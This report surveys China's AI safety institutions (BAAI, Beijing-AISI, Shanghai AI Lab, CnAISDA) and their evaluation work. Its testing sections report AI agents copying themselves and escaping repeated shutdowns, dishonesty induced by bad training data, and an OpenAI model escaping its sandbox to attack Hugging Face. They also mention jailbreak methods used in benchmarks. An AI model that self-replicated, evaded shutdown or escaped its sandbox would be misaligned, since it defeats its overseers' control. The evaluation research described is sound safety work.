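# The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in China's network of AI safety institutions

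## What are BAAI, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Shanghai AI Lab?

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a state-backed, non-profit research laboratory. Its researchers built some of China's first very large AI models, and several well-known Chinese AI companies grew out of it. It is one of the eight founding members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that China presented in February 2025 as its equivalent of other countries' AI safety institutes.

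It is easy to confuse BAAI with two other institutions, or its role with theirs. Like BAAI, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab) is state-backed and belongs to CnAISDA, and it does a lot of the same kind of work. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is a separate body that is also in Beijing. Its name is roughly what one would expect of an official Chinese safety institute, but it is not on CnAISDA's list of members.

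### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute, or AISI, is a government-backed technical body that works on the safety of advanced AI. The United States and Britain set up theirs in late 2023, and Japan, Singapore and others followed. Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, give these bodies three core functions, which they take from an earlier study that Guest wrote with Renan Araujo and Kristina Fort:

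- technical research, especially safety evaluations, meaning tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities or a tendency to use them;
- standard-setting;
- cooperation, both between institutions at home and with other countries.

A Chinese laboratory can do a great deal of one and very little of another, so it helps to ask about them separately.

The word "safety" translates 安全 (*anquan*), which means both safety and security. *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford-hosted project on Chinese technology policy, notes that the same word appears in the ordinary Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity, and that balancing *anquan* against development is one of Xi Jinping's core messages. At an international AI summit the term clearly means "AI safety", but inside China it carries both senses. Elmgren and Guest cite the China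 analyst Matt Sheehan, who found that when the Communist Party talks of making AI *anquan*, reliable and controllable, it has mostly meant national security and sovereign control over the technology, and much less whether the systems behave safely.

In October 2023 the China Cyberspace Security Association, an industry body that the internet regulator manages, set up an expert committee on AI *anquan* governance, with BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab as its two vice-chairs. According to Elmgren and Guest, the committee later published the first officially promoted corpus of Chinese-language text, work that is hard to fit under any of the three functions. BAAI's own testing platform has a "safety and values" category that includes both slander of the Communist Party and help with cyberattacks. The word *anquan* in an institution's name is therefore little guide to whether its staff work on censorship,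 data security, loss of human control over AI, or some mixture.

### BAAI

BAAI was founded on 14 November 2018 at a technology convention in Beijing, with the science minister Wang Zhigang and the city's mayor Chen Jining as witnesses, according to *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean*, a Peking University news item (Deng, 2018). The Beijing Municipal Government says that the city's science and technology commission and Haidian District launched it. BAAI was the city's third "new research and development institution", after institutes for brain research and quantum information.

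BAAI also has backers beyond the city government. Elmgren and Guest list the national Ministry of Science and Technology as a funder along with the city. The ChinAI newsletter's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) names Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Baidu, Xiaomi and Megvii as supporters, and the news site Huanqiu adds ByteDance and Meituan. In a text that Tsinghua's careers office posted, BAAI similarly describes itself as a non-profit institute whose founding members include leading AI companies, universities and research institutes.

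Huang Tiejun, a Peking University computer scientist, was BAAI's first dean. Wang Zhongyuan, who had spent more than six years at Microsoft Research Asia and later became a vice-president at an internet company, took over the post in 2024. English texts call the post both "dean" and "president". Elmgren and Guest, writing in October 2024, still named Huang as dean and Zhang Hongjiang as chairman. By June 2026 Huang was chairman, according to *一场关于AI创新与未来的对话* by the China Youth Daily reporter Jia (2026).

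BAAI made its name with large models. According to Jia, it began work on them in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and in March 2021 released WuDao 1.0, which Jia describes as China's first very large model system. People who had worked on BAAI projects left to found Zhipu, Moonshot AI, ModelBest and the robotics firm Galbot. Wang treats such spin-offs as BAAI's purpose. In *AI浪潮录｜王仲远* (2026), an interview with Beike Finance, the finance desk of the Beijing News, he said that BAAI takes on what universities can't do and companies won't, then hands a project to the market once it is mature. He compared the early BAAI to OpenAI, since both were non-profits under a board. OpenAI went commercial, while BAAI spun companies out and now receives research money from them.

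BAAI no longer focuses mainly on language models. Wang told Luo (2026), in *AI的下一场革命，智源“押注”世界模型*, that BAAI had finished its exploratory work on them about two years earlier. Its researchers now concentrate on "world models", which predict the next physical state of a scene, whereas language models predict the next word. Safety comes into this work mostly through robots. Wang argued to Beike Finance that a machine that hands an old person a cup of scalding water can do irreversible harm. He said BAAI planned to publish safety tests and standards for physical AI in December 2026.

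BAAI's early contribution to AI governance was the Beijing AI Principles. It unveiled them on 25 May 2019 with Peking University, Tsinghua, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). Most of the text is general ethics, but it also calls on developers to keep making AI systems more controllable and encourages continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. BAAI led the release, but the lead drafter was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*.

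### Beijing-AISI

Zeng Yi is the main reason people confuse the two Beijing institutions. He ran a centre inside BAAI, but his biographies give it different names. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Yi Zeng* lists him as founding director of BAAI's Research Center for AI Ethics and Sustainable Development. GESDA, a science-diplomacy foundation in Geneva, uses "AI Ethics and Safety" in the centre's name, and Tsinghua CISS, a security-policy centre at Tsinghua University, uses "AI Ethics and Governance". These are most likely different English names for the same centre.

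Beijing-AISI came later, launching in September 2024 according to DigiChina. Zeng (2024) had signed *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* as its director by 19 September. The essay calls for countries to plan together for both present-day risks and catastrophic or existential risks from advanced AI. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* gives his title as founding dean and lists about a dozen other positions. These include a professorship at the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and a seat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, but no post at BAAI.

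The two institutions also answer to different parts of the city government. The science and technology commission and Haidian District set up BAAI. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises Beijing-AISI, according to a profile hosted by Beijing Normal University, one of the institute's academic partners. The other partners include teams from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University, Tsinghua and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The profile does not list BAAI as a partner.

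BAAI is a general AI laboratory that does some safety work, whereas Beijing-AISI exists for safety and governance. Beijing-AISI lists its fields as risk monitoring, evaluations, safeguards, ethics and governance, and says it is working with partners on an ethics and safety evaluation system and on "Safe AI Foundational Models". According to the Beijing Normal University profile, it also links research to industry self-regulation and government oversight, works on long-term risks and takes part in international exchange. Beijing-AISI's stated work therefore covers more of an AISI's job than BAAI's does, but it has no seat in CnAISDA. Several of the institutions it works with do, including the Institute of Automation, where Zeng is a professor.

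### Shanghai AI Lab

Shanghai AI Lab is more like BAAI. City officials unveiled it in 2020 at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. Elmgren and Guest confirmed that it received funding from the Shanghai municipal government and thought the national government might also fund it, since some unofficial sources call it a "national lab". Its stated aims, which do not include safety, are to support China's AI industry and to become a world-famous source of original AI theory and technology.

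Shanghai AI Lab's first director was Tang Xiao'ou, who had founded the computer-vision company SenseTime and who died in late 2023. Zhou Bowen, who had been a researcher at IBM for many years, had succeeded him by mid-2024. At the 2024 World AI Conference, Zhou argued that safety technology had fallen behind capabilities and should advance at the same pace. He calls this idea the "AI-45° Law", after the diagonal on a graph of safety against capabilities.

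The same month, July 2024, the laboratory and the city government announced a joint Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory. Its name is very similar to Beijing-AISI's, but in Shanghai, unlike in Beijing, the big state-backed laboratory is a partner in the city's safety body.

### The survey of October 2024

Elmgren and Guest published their survey a month before the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes (AISIs). China had no official AISI to send, so foreign institutes had to work out which Chinese organizations to talk to instead.

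They first went through English-language work on Chinese AI governance, including publications by the consultancy Concordia AI, a series by Sheehan and a book chapter by the legal scholar Angela Zhang, and noted every institution that seemed to perform an AISI's functions. They then searched Google and Sogou in Chinese for two translations of "AI safety institute", and for "AI safety" combined with words for testing, standards and international cooperation. Finally, they ran similar searches on Chinese government websites.

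To be included, an institution had to perform at least one of the three functions. If this was only a small part of its work, it was expected to show more than one sign of commitment, such as several publications. It also had to be part of the government or have close ties to it, which ruled out most university groups and companies.

Elmgren and Guest identified five institutions as the most promising partners. They recommended CAICT for evaluations, a national standards committee called TC260 for standards, and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance for international cooperation. They recommended Shanghai AI Lab for technical research, evaluations and international cooperation, and BAAI only for international cooperation.

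The paper credited both BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab with all three functions. BAAI had an evaluation platform, had contributed to at least three national standards, and supplied the chair of an international working group on testing language models. The paper's narrower recommendation for BAAI reflected a judgment that it contributed most through international dialogue. BAAI's 2023 and 2024 conferences each included a forum on AI safety, with foreign speakers such as Stuart Russell and Victoria Krakovna. BAAI had also co-hosted one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and foreign scientists sign joint statements on AI risk, and people from BAAI had signed all three statements issued by then.

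The authors also gave weight to the worries of BAAI's leaders about extreme risks, which seems the weakest of their reasons. Huang had co-written a 2021 paper on how very capable AI might escape human control, though he did not list BAAI as his affiliation on it. In June 2026, Jia reported that Huang, speaking at BAAI's conference, had called words like "control" and "ensure" unrealistic and said that people and AI agents should find a way to coexist. He may not have changed his mind, since someone can doubt that control is possible and be worried for that reason. Still, it's hard to predict a laboratory's research programme from its chairman's remarks on stage.

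Elmgren and Guest had a strong technical case for recommending Shanghai AI Lab, whose researchers had published several safety tests, including some on AI assistance with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They acknowledged that the case for international cooperation was much weaker. The laboratory intended to do more abroad but had few examples to show, whereas BAAI was recommended for international work it had already done.

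The authors considered each institution's suitability as well as its output. The director of Peng Cheng Lab, a state-funded laboratory in Shenzhen, had written in detail about losing control of AI, but the authors thought the lab's military ties made it a poor partner for foreigners. They had a similar objection to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, because of its central role in censorship.

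All of this is desk research on open sources, which favours institutions that publish papers and put their conference programmes online. It is also advice to foreigners about whom to approach. It can't show that anyone in the Chinese government gave BAAI one job and Shanghai AI Lab another.

The survey's guess at which institutions would matter held up fairly well. When CnAISDA appeared four months later, its members included three of the five institutions Elmgren and Guest had recommended (BAAI, CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab), as well as Tsinghua, the parent of a fourth. They did not include the new municipal safety bodies in Beijing and Shanghai, which Elmgren and Guest had suspected might be hoping for official recognition. In August 2025 IAPS, the think tank that published the survey, added a note to its summary page, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, saying that China now had an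 official counterpart and that the survey had already described most of its members.

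## Why did China set up a network instead of one safety institute, and what is BAAI's part in it?

In June 2024, Chinese speakers at BAAI's annual conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. Eight months later China launched CnAISDA, an association of eight existing institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of the months in between. The paper, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, draws on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents.

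### From Beijing to Paris

The BAAI conference included a panel on AI safety with Chinese and Western participants. Several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about a Chinese safety institute in response to comments by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on AI risk. Singer and colleagues treat this as the first indication that China might set one up. They don't name the panellists, so BAAI's only clear contribution was hosting the discussion.

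In July, two senior computer scientists argued at a conference that China should have its own institute and join the growing international network, according to Elmgren and Guest in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, published that November. They were Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu.

The same month, the Communist Party's leaders held their Third Plenum, a meeting that set economic and social policy for the next five years. Its decision included a goal of establishing an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", alongside measures on pandemics and cybersecurity. It didn't specify which AI risks the system was for, and the official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. Many observers still took it as a hint that China would create a national institute to test advanced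 models. But CnAISDA is more of an engagement platform than a supervision system, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 article in AI Frontiers by the same Carnegie authors. The plenum probably made it easier to argue for an institute, but it's weak evidence that the leadership had already decided to create one.

Several groups were by then positioning themselves for the role. Zeng Yi, who later became head of Beijing-AISI, had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" on 19 June 2024 and called it complementary to the safety institutes. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* casts doubt on whether it was a real hub, because its homepage existed only in English and linked to work that its listed members had already done. Shanghai's municipal safety laboratory followed in July and Beijing-AISI in September. Beijing-AISI put "AISI" in its abbreviation and hosted Britain's institute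 for a meeting in October. Elmgren and Guest concluded that both cities' bodies were competing for promotion to the national level, though they inferred this from how the bodies behaved and cited no formal contest.

Zeng also gave a speech at the United Nations that September, with a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly analogous to a safety institute. The name is a literal translation of CnAISDA's current Chinese name. DigiChina found a separate website with the same Chinese name, first archived that month, which listed no people or organizations. So both the name and the idea of a network were circulating about five months before the launch.

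The international network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them, although some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting as individuals.

The best account of how plans for the meeting affected Beijing is a footnote by Sheehan in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to China's AI bureaucracy published after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. China did not want to be excluded, and foreign AI policy contacts told the Chinese side that it would need its own institute even to be considered. Some leading Chinese experts then pressed the government to form one, and the bureaucracy debated the proposal through the late summer and autumn.

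The organizers didn't apply that condition to everyone. They invited Kenya and Australia, as Elmgren and Guest pointed out, though neither had an institute at the time. China also had a reason to hesitate, since it would have been embarrassing to copy a Western model to join a Western-led group and then not be invited. DigiChina considered this explanation, bureaucratic friction, and deliberate exclusion by the organizers, and couldn't tell which was right.

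CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance organized the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a state-backed laboratory that Yao leads. Xue Lan, who heads the Tsinghua institute and advises China's State Council, chaired the event and introduced CnAISDA as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute.

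### Members, staff and government backing

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organization, sorts the eight founding members into three types:

- universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- state-backed laboratories: BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
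- government-affiliated think tanks: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the industry ministry.

CCID stands out among the members because it mostly provides research and support services to government and industry bodies, and Singer and colleagues found little in its record specific to AI. They suggest that it might handle coordination, or might argue for industrial development among members more concerned with safety.

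Beijing-AISI is not a member, but Zeng appears on CnAISDA's website as an expert from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In February 2025 the site listed ten experts. The AI Frontiers article identifies Yao, Xue, Zeng, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, Wei Kai of CAICT and Xu Wei of Tsinghua. None of them represents BAAI, though it may have someone among the experts the article doesn't name.

CnAISDA's address, telephone number and many of its leading figures are at Tsinghua University, the network's hub. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, and its website had no Chinese version. The AI Frontiers article reported the same lack of staff and money in October. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

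CnAISDA's tie to the government became a little clearer over time. At the launch, only its backers vouched for official support. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who became CnAISDA's main public champion, wrote that it was "established with government support". According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the first public confirmation from an official came in July 2025, when Huo Fupeng said at the World AI Conference that several institutions had set up CnAISDA with the government's support. Huo directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, which also coordinates AI policy between ministries. Sheehan reports that he and others had heard that CnAISDA sits under the NDRC without formally being part of the government. This is second-hand, but it fits Huo's appearance and an earlier guess from Carnegie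 that the NDRC was the sponsor.

People have read too much into the name. It puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that this may emphasize safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. But the English order was not settled at the launch. Tsinghua's report on the event, the Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), has "development" first in its headline and "safety" first in its last paragraph. People still working out a translation could easily have produced the difference. The Chinese name also calls the body a "network" (网络), as Fu did in English. The English name may use "association" to avoid confusion with the international network that China had not joined.

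This structure had not visibly changed much by the summer of 2026. In July, the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) still described CnAISDA as a "collaborative network" and listed the same eight founders. It also said CnAISDA would continue to advance research on safety evaluation and promote safety standards, which goes beyond hosting dialogue, but it didn't mention any staff or budget for this work. Earlier that year, Sheehan could not tell whether CnAISDA had any power beyond that of its members.

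### Did the state want to avoid picking a winner?

Singer and colleagues argue that a network spared the government from having to "pick winners". Several institutions had overlapping claims to expertise in AI safety. Making one of them the national institute would have raised it above the others and perhaps committed the government to a choice of who should eventually test or regulate advanced models. With a network, the government could draw on all of them and leave that choice open.

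The membership fits this quite well. Neither city's new safety body got the national title, but both camps have a place in the network. Zeng is among the experts, and Shanghai AI Lab, whose governance centre co-founded the Shanghai body, is a member.

However, the argument works better for domestic authority than for diplomacy. The government may not have chosen who would do the testing at home, but Tsinghua ended up with most of the representation abroad. It provides the contact point, and four of the six Chinese speakers named in its report on the Paris launch were Tsinghua professors. Yao also runs the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, so his influence extends to a second member.

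The argument also infers a motive from an effect. A network lets China avoid choosing a single institution, but that doesn't show that anyone set it up for this reason, and the Carnegie paper doesn't cite an official who says so.

Canada, France and India also spread the work of a safety institute across existing organizations. Canada's example came earlier than the other two and may have had some influence on China. France and India announced their versions only in January 2025, four months after Zeng's slide at the United Nations, so at most they made it easier to present a network in Paris as a normal kind of safety institute.

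The evidence for bureaucratic rivalry is stronger because it concerns the decision itself, whereas the Carnegie argument is inferred from the result. People told Sheehan that parts of the bureaucracy had competed to own the new body before the government settled on an association. Sheehan warns, however, that outsiders find such rivalries very hard to understand and that parts of the guide are informed speculation.

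The two explanations are similar but differ on how much control the government had. In the Carnegie version, the government gains flexibility by declining to choose. If rivalry is the main cause, the government may have wanted a single institute but been unable to settle who would run it. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended side events in Paris, leans towards the second explanation. It suggests that Chinese research institutions had no unified leadership on AI safety and that the government either had not decided on its approach or preferred the status quo for the time being. Either explanation would lead one to expect an association with no staff.

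Much of the outcome may also have a more practical explanation. China needed a body that could talk to foreign safety institutes, and a major summit was coming up in Paris. That required a name, a few eminent speakers and an address, which Tsinghua could supply without a new agency. CnAISDA's launch abroad and English-only website suggest that its immediate purpose was to deal with foreign institutes. If so, the government was hardly choosing a winner among Chinese institutions, because it wasn't yet giving any of them the powers that would have made the choice important.

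Rivalry and the wish to be represented internationally are probably enough to explain the network. It is plausible that China also deliberately kept its options open, but the public record can be explained without assuming this.

### What membership means for BAAI

Membership gives BAAI official standing. BAAI is one of eight institutions that the government supports as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, and Singer and colleagues expect members to gain political influence from the association. Membership also gives BAAI a recognized route to foreign institutes that might not have approached it directly. But BAAI already had a prestigious conference and international contacts, so this route is less useful to it than to a member such as CCID.

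There is little sign that BAAI helps to run CnAISDA. Before the launch, Elmgren and Guest named BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun, among several people who might be involved in a Chinese institute, and considered Yao the natural choice to lead it. Yao became one of CnAISDA's leading figures, and Zhou of Shanghai AI Lab, also on their list, became one of its experts. Observers have not reported a role for Huang. BAAI had representatives at the Paris event, but Tsinghua's report doesn't summarize a speech by any of them. Sheehan's examples of members with a significant role in testing and policy are Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT.

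Carnegie's June 2025 paper counts BAAI, with CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, among the members that had done substantial work on safety evaluations. The AI Frontiers article by the same writers, published four months later, mentions evaluations only for the other two and describes BAAI as a convener and hub for technical AI development in Beijing. These descriptions are compatible, but neither is a job that CnAISDA assigned to BAAI.

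CnAISDA's members seem to have very few obligations to it. Each keeps its independent identity, and CnAISDA has no known staff who could direct or check its members' work. BAAI has no known duty to continue its safety research, test models for the association, share its results or give up its own foreign contacts. Even the safety commitments that CnAISDA helped to relaunch in July 2025 are for companies to sign.

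## Who studies and tests AI risks inside China?

CnAISDA has no testing staff, so separate institutions do the work, and not all of them belong to the association. Shanghai AI Lab has published the most on frontier AI risks, the severe dangers that the most capable systems might pose, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. Beijing-AISI's very broad set of tests covers some of the same risks. BAAI has run a testing platform since at least 2023, but its published work is mostly about how capable models are and how well they resist misuse. None of the three has any known power to make a company hand over a model.

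### Shanghai AI Lab

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a method for judging how dangerous a model is and what its developer should do about it. For each risk, an assessor asks where the model will run, where the threat would come from, and which abilities the model would need to cause harm. The assessor then sets a red line, which marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line, which gives early warning of that outcome. Models below the yellow line are in a green zone and can go into normal use with monitoring. Models past the yellow line need stronger safeguards and a restricted release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should stop building or deploying it.

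Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models this way, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. None crossed a red line, according to its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Seven months later, version 1.5 of the report (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated five of the seven risk areas and added newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Risk area | July 2025 | February 2026 |
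|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models green | Limited success in 17 new, harder scenarios |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Most models possibly yellow | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Extra training made two Qwen models 62% and 49% less easily swayed |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | 1–5% of bad training data was enough to cause dishonesty on unrelated subjects |
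| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green | Agents that learned from their own experience drifted towards unsafe behaviour |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Most agents copied themselves, but few escaped repeated shutdowns |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned | No update |

The July result on self-replication is less reassuring than it sounds, because the tests could place a model in the yellow zone but not in the red. Crossing the red line would mean copying on a scale that disrupts digital infrastructure, and the laboratory acknowledged that current sandboxed tests can't measure that. The researchers told AI agents to keep an online service running under heavy load and watched whether they copied themselves. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model never did, the middle one did in 40% of runs, and the largest did every time.

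The July report is also inconsistent about which models are in the yellow zone. The summary lists only some reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The detailed results also put Qwen2.5-72B in the zone, though it isn't a reasoning model, and suggest that reasoning tends to make agents more restrained.

For version 1.5, Liu and colleagues made the test harsher with an automated process that kept shutting down the agent's copies. They ran it on 21 versions of older models. Most agents started extra copies, but few set up a separate deployment that the shutdowns couldn't reach. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 70% of runs and DeepSeek-V3 in half. The instructions had told the agents to keep their service available, so the scores are better evidence of skill at that job than of any drive to survive.

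The cyberattack results quickly became outdated. Testing ended on 31 January 2026, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the threat from advanced autonomous attacks was still low. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that by that summer an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

All these tests measure what a model does but reveal little about why. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents two open-source tools from Shanghai AI Lab that are meant to link a model's behavior to its causes. DeepSafe runs a model through more than 20 existing sets of safety tests and scores the answers. DeepScan gives the model safe, harmful and borderline requests and records its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. It then measures, for instance, how far apart the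 activations for safe and harmful requests are. The tools share data formats, so researchers can compare a model's test scores with these internal measurements.

Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, places safe and harmful requests extremely far apart, but it scored only 72% on a general safety test and 40% on a test of medical hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues infer that such extreme separation makes a model bad at judging borderline cases. That is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison between models. Showing that the separation causes the errors would require changing it and checking whether the scores change.

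DeepSafe also scored 14 models in nine categories of frontier risk. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had the highest overall score, 75%, but tied for last on manipulation with 1%, so a model can have a high average and still fail one category almost completely.

### Beijing-AISI

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides AI risks into 20 categories and 94 narrower ones. Of the seven "fundamental" categories, six cover familiar harms such as privacy violations, hate speech and help with crime, and the seventh covers unsafe behaviour by AI agents acting on their own. Five "extended" categories cover robots, scientific research, manipulation and deception, the environment, and catastrophic or existential risks. The other eight cover particular fields, such as healthcare and finance.

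The team tested 22 models from seven families, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen. They first made direct requests, then tried five methods of bypassing the models' safeguards. Among the 18 models ranked, the Claude models were the safest, with the DeepSeek and GPT models level or close behind. Llama models looked safe under direct requests, but their failure rate rose at least several-fold under attack.

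Nearly all the models did well on the familiar harms and in the industry categories, but much worse on autonomous agents, science, robots, manipulation and catastrophic risks. Tong and colleagues think this is because developers have had years to train their models against the familiar harms, which is probably right.

Their evidence for a general trade-off between reasoning and safety is weaker. They found that a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 tuned for long reasoning was less safe than the ordinary version, but one pair of models can't establish a general pattern. In Shanghai's DeepSight tests, reasoning models were only slightly less safe than others on text (71% against 73%) and slightly safer when the tests included images.

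Most of the benchmark's authors belong to both Beijing-AISI and the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. The Institute of Automation, a CnAISDA member, leads the laboratory, according to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*.

Zeng Yi's group also writes about risk for governments. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), and Beijing-AISI staff helped write it. It sorts frontier risks into five areas and treats crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing because they already cause harm. It recommends pre-deployment tests, with thresholds set in advance, for dangers that might be widespread and irreversible. The group also assessed how well 24 countries had prepared and found that fewer than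 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

### BAAI

BAAI's main testing platform is FlagEval. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of testing methods, describes how FlagEval separates the ability being tested from the task and the scoring method. For example, someone testing reasoning could keep the same task and change the scoring method. FlagEval also uses human judges for open-ended questions.

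FlagEval has a "safety and values" category, but much of BAAI's work on the platform concerns ordinary performance. *FlagEval Findings Report* (Qin, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of reasoning models on text and image questions whose answers a computer can check. Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's dean, contributed to the report. The team set out to learn what the models were good and bad at, though they hoped the findings would also help with risk control and the monitoring of models' behaviour.

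FlagSafe, which BAAI released in May 2026, is more clearly about safety. BAAI's partners include Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Beihang University, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026). (Zhiyuan is BAAI's Chinese name.) The platform combines several research projects on red teaming (trying to make a model misbehave), defences against such attempts, and "white box" study of a model's internals.

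Researchers could use any of these methods to study either abusive chatbot replies or chatbot help with biological weapons. The announcement doesn't mention weapons, self-replication or loss of control. FlagSafe may include such tests, but BAAI's public material fits ordinary misuse and robustness better than frontier risk, and includes nothing comparable to Shanghai's risk reports or the catastrophic-risk part of ForesightSafety Bench. The October 2024 survey recommended Shanghai AI Lab for technical research and BAAI only for international cooperation, which still looks reasonable on this point.

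### Does Shanghai build the tests while Beijing chooses the risks?

Paul Triolo, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, thinks a division of labour is emerging between Shanghai and Beijing. In his part of the report by Graylin and colleagues on the July 2026 World AI Conference, he writes that Shanghai is building much of the technical infrastructure for testing frontier models. He says that in Beijing, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and Beijing-AISI work out which risks to test for, and why. He does not include BAAI in this division of labour.

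Triolo's case for Shanghai AI Lab is strong. The lab trains large models itself, so its engineers know firsthand how such models work, and it maintains OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform. Zeng's group spends more of its effort on classifying risks and advising governments.

The published work doesn't fit neatly into a division where Beijing defines the risks and Shanghai tests for them. Triolo gives ForesightSafety Bench as an example of Beijing defining the risks, but it is also a set of tests, with results for 22 models. Tong and colleagues discuss Shanghai's risk report by name, but they complain that existing tests focus too much on known hazards, and they built their own. If the two cities had agreed to split the work, Beijing-AISI would probably have passed its list of risks to Shanghai.

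Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing-based Concordia AI wrote a framework that helps define what counts as an unacceptable risk. Concordia has since worked with the developer Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) on another, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), for models that anyone can download.

BAAI fits Triolo's geographical split worst of all, because it is in Beijing but its FlagEval and FlagSafe are used for testing. It also has a small presence on the other side of the split. One BAAI employee contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), but the contributor list for the 2026 report includes nobody from BAAI.

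Triolo also argues that the spread of work across institutions is deliberate, since China handles semiconductors and quantum technology in a similar way. He is arguing by analogy and doesn't cite any official assignment of roles. A simpler explanation is that each institution works on what interests its staff and funders, and that some of this work happens to be complementary.

### Can anyone make a company take a test?

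Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab can legally demand a model from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. The lab can still test a great deal because many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, but by then it's too late to stop the release.

Shanghai AI Lab also competes with the companies whose models it tests, so they might understandably hesitate to show it an unreleased model. There is no sign so far that the laboratory favours its own models, and its InternLM3-8B came eleventh of 14 in DeepSight's frontier-risk ranking. However, the lists of models in its two big risk reports include none of its own. BAAI has a milder version of the same problem because it receives research money from companies that grew out of it.

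CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, comes closer to being an official tester. It launched its safety tests in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to recruit companies. In the 2026 round, CAICT registers companies, runs the tests in June and July, then issues certificates and publicizes results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). The announcement invites companies to take part, so a developer that expects a bad result can presumably stay away.

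In 2025 CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymizes most of its results, which makes it harder for outsiders to pressure a developer.

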